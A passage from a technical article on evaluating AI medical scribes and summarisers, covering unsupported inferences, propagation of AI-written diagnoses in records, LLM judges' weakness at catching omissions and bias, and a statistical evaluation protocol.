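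On the first view, the consultation supports the diagnosis. The symptoms, the ibuprofen and the family history all point to an ulcer, and the doctor's orders suggest that the doctor suspected one too. Without a diagnosis, the note would record a treatment without a reason. On the strict view, the diagnosis is an error because the doctor said tests were needed, and a later reader could mistake an open question for a settled one. Even on the first view, the note arguably goes too far because it omits "likely", which Vachhani and colleagues include in their example of a valid inference, "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease).

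Other parts of the note are harder to defend. It describes the patient as "Alert, in no acute distress", which the more permissive judge accepted as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but nobody mentions vital signs in the consultation. The note also gives him a "15 pack-year" smoking history, which would mean a pack a day for 15 years, but he said only that he had smoked for about 15 years.

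A test for a domain prior has to check whether the model inferred a statement from this patient's facts or wrote something that suits any patient of this kind. Changing the facts can show which it did. If the transcript no longer mentions ibuprofen, ulcers in the family or pain after meals, a diagnosis inferred from those facts should disappear or become less certain, while one that comes from the prior will tend to stay. A judge that accepts anything medically reasonable can't tell the two apart, because a domain prior mostly produces medically reasonable statements.

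The judge's instructions must stay the same before and after the correction, because a change of wording between the two tests could easily hide the correction's effect or create a false one. Fox and colleagues gave one model the same 1,295 suspected errors and the same evidence under two different instructions. The model upheld 9.3% of the errors when told to dismiss an error wherever that was defensible, and 79.0% when told to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

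### When one model's output becomes another's source

Unsupported inferences can also spread, because other models may later read the note. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) studied this using the records of 300 hospital admissions from before AI-written notes. Models read all the notes from an admission and wrote the discharge summary's section on the patient's stay.

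In the first experiment, which tested note bloat, the researchers inserted summaries that another model had written from the earlier notes, until these made up 5% to 50% of the record. Control records had the same amount of text added in the same places, but taken from earlier human notes or standard boilerplate. At 50%, an automatic judge rated the main model's output 0.47 points less accurate on a five-point scale with the AI summaries than with snippets of human notes, and 0.43 points less accurate than with boilerplate. With AI summaries, the output was longer and contained more claims that the clinician's own summary lacked.

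As a further control, a model reworded the copied human notes without changing their content. ROUGE-L barely changed, so the harm came from the AI summaries' content, not their wording. The harm was modest, about half the normal variation between two runs of the same model.

The second experiment tested diagnostic overcall, recording a possible diagnosis that the record does not support. A model reworded one passage to make the control record. The altered record was identical except that the model added to the same passage, as an open possibility, a diagnosis that the researchers had not found anywhere in the record. The propagation rate is the share of cases in which the later summary mentioned the diagnosis for the altered record but not for the control.

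| Model reading the record | Diagnosis common with the patient's main condition | Diagnosis rare with it |
|---|---|---|
| Main model (Gemma-4-26B) | 24.6% | 16.1% |
| Five other models | 5.8–31.2% | 2.5–23.9% |

A domain prior would make the common diagnoses spread more. They did in the main model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The models almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and presented it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. The experiment covered only summaries, so the effect on a model's own diagnosis of the patient is unknown.

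Only 2 of 70 comparisons of whole-summary scores showed a detectable change, and both changes were small. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases judged 14 of the added diagnoses to be overcalls. Seven of these had reached the later summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Liu and colleagues had picked equal numbers of cases with and without propagation, so seven out of 14 is not an estimate of how often overcalls usually propagate.

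The later models' summaries were faithful to their source because the diagnosis was in the record, so a test that compares each summary with the record would miss the error. When a record already contains AI-written text, testers have to trace claims back to the original recording, examination or test result.

### Omissions and biased judges

A correction that is too strong makes a model leave things out, and model judges detect omissions poorly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) paired complete clinical notes with copies that contained one error. It measured how often a judge gave the flawed copy the lower score, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79–94% when the copy had added or altered content and 50–63% when it had an omission.

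Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one worked better. One such method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. Another, which did everything in a single prompt, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both still missed most omissions, so people need to count the omissions themselves.

A clinician's note is not a reliable list of what the output should contain. In the same study, a model-run audit found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in each of the 98 clinician-written notes it checked. Some of these mismatches are legitimate. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) separates claims that the transcript supports from those the clinician added from the examination, the chart or their own judgement. A scribe given only the recording had no source for the second kind.

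Judges can also share the prior that a correction is meant to remove. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models turn short data entries about Czech and Slovak topics into sentences. Some entries were true, and others had a detail replaced with a false one, which a faithful sentence had to repeat. On a five-point scale for faithfulness, the judge Kimi K3 rated sentences from false entries 0.05 points lower than those from true ones. When DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the same sentences, the difference was 0.18 points.

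The researchers also rated 648 sentences themselves. Comparing a judge with people separately for each group reveals its bias:

bias = (judge − people on true entries) − (judge − people on false entries)

For Kimi K3, the bias is 0.35 − 0.16 = 0.19. This is almost four times the 0.05 difference that the judge reported, so the models may not have been less faithful to false entries at all. The 648 sentences included extra difficult cases, so subtracting one number from the other would not give a reliable answer. Overall agreement did not reveal the bias. DeepSeek's ratings were within one point of the human ratings 81% of the time on the sentences used to tune its instructions.

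This study tested facts rather than topics, but a judge with a prior toward warnings in economic news could miss an invented warning in the same way. In the formula for a summariser, typical articles replace true entries and unusual articles replace false ones.

### An evaluation protocol

The following protocol is for a summariser, and assumes that the correction's strength is already fixed.

1. Write down which paraphrases and inferences count as supported. List the typical words and claims to look for, using what the model writes without an article. Decide how much loss on typical articles is acceptable.
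2. Summarise the typical and unusual articles set aside during tuning, 200 of each, with and without the correction. Score a random sentence from each article as a baseline.
3. Have two people label the claims in a random sample of the summaries without knowing which system wrote them. The labels are "stated", "inferred from particular facts" and "unsupported". They should also mark which unsupported claims are typical of the topic.
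4. Before anyone reads the summaries, list the facts that each one needs. Count the missing facts, and count separately the typical words that the article supported but the correction removed.
5. Ask readers which of the two summaries of an article would be more useful to them.
6. If a model judges the remaining summaries, calculate its bias with the formula above. If the bias is as large as the effect of the correction, use another judge or more human labels.
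7. Report typical and unusual articles separately, with confidence intervals.

The sample in step 3 should include claims that no detector has flagged. In Fox and colleagues' test of commercial scribes, two clinicians reviewed a total of 46 suspected errors and accepted 45 as errors, including 13 that the automatic reviewers had rejected. The researchers note that the clinicians may have tended to agree with whatever they were asked to check.

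For the confidence intervals, let r be the number of summaries that the correction repaired, b the number it broke and n the number of articles. The net change is (r − b)/n, and its 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(r + b − (r − b)²/n) / n

The table applies this to invented results.

| Articles | Repaired | Broken | Net change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 unusual | 30 | 12 | +9 points | +2.8 to +15.2 |
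| 200 typical | 3 | 9 | −3 points | −6.4 to +0.4 |

The correction clearly helped on unusual articles. On typical ones, the results are consistent with a loss of anywhere from zero to six points, so a tester who had decided to accept a loss of at most two points would need more articles to tell whether the correction met that limit. If the test includes several summaries per article, the formula makes the interval too narrow. Repeatedly resampling whole articles avoids this problem. If one in ten articles the system handles in real use is unusual, the best estimate of the overall change is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.8 points. By that estimate, the system would do better without the correction.
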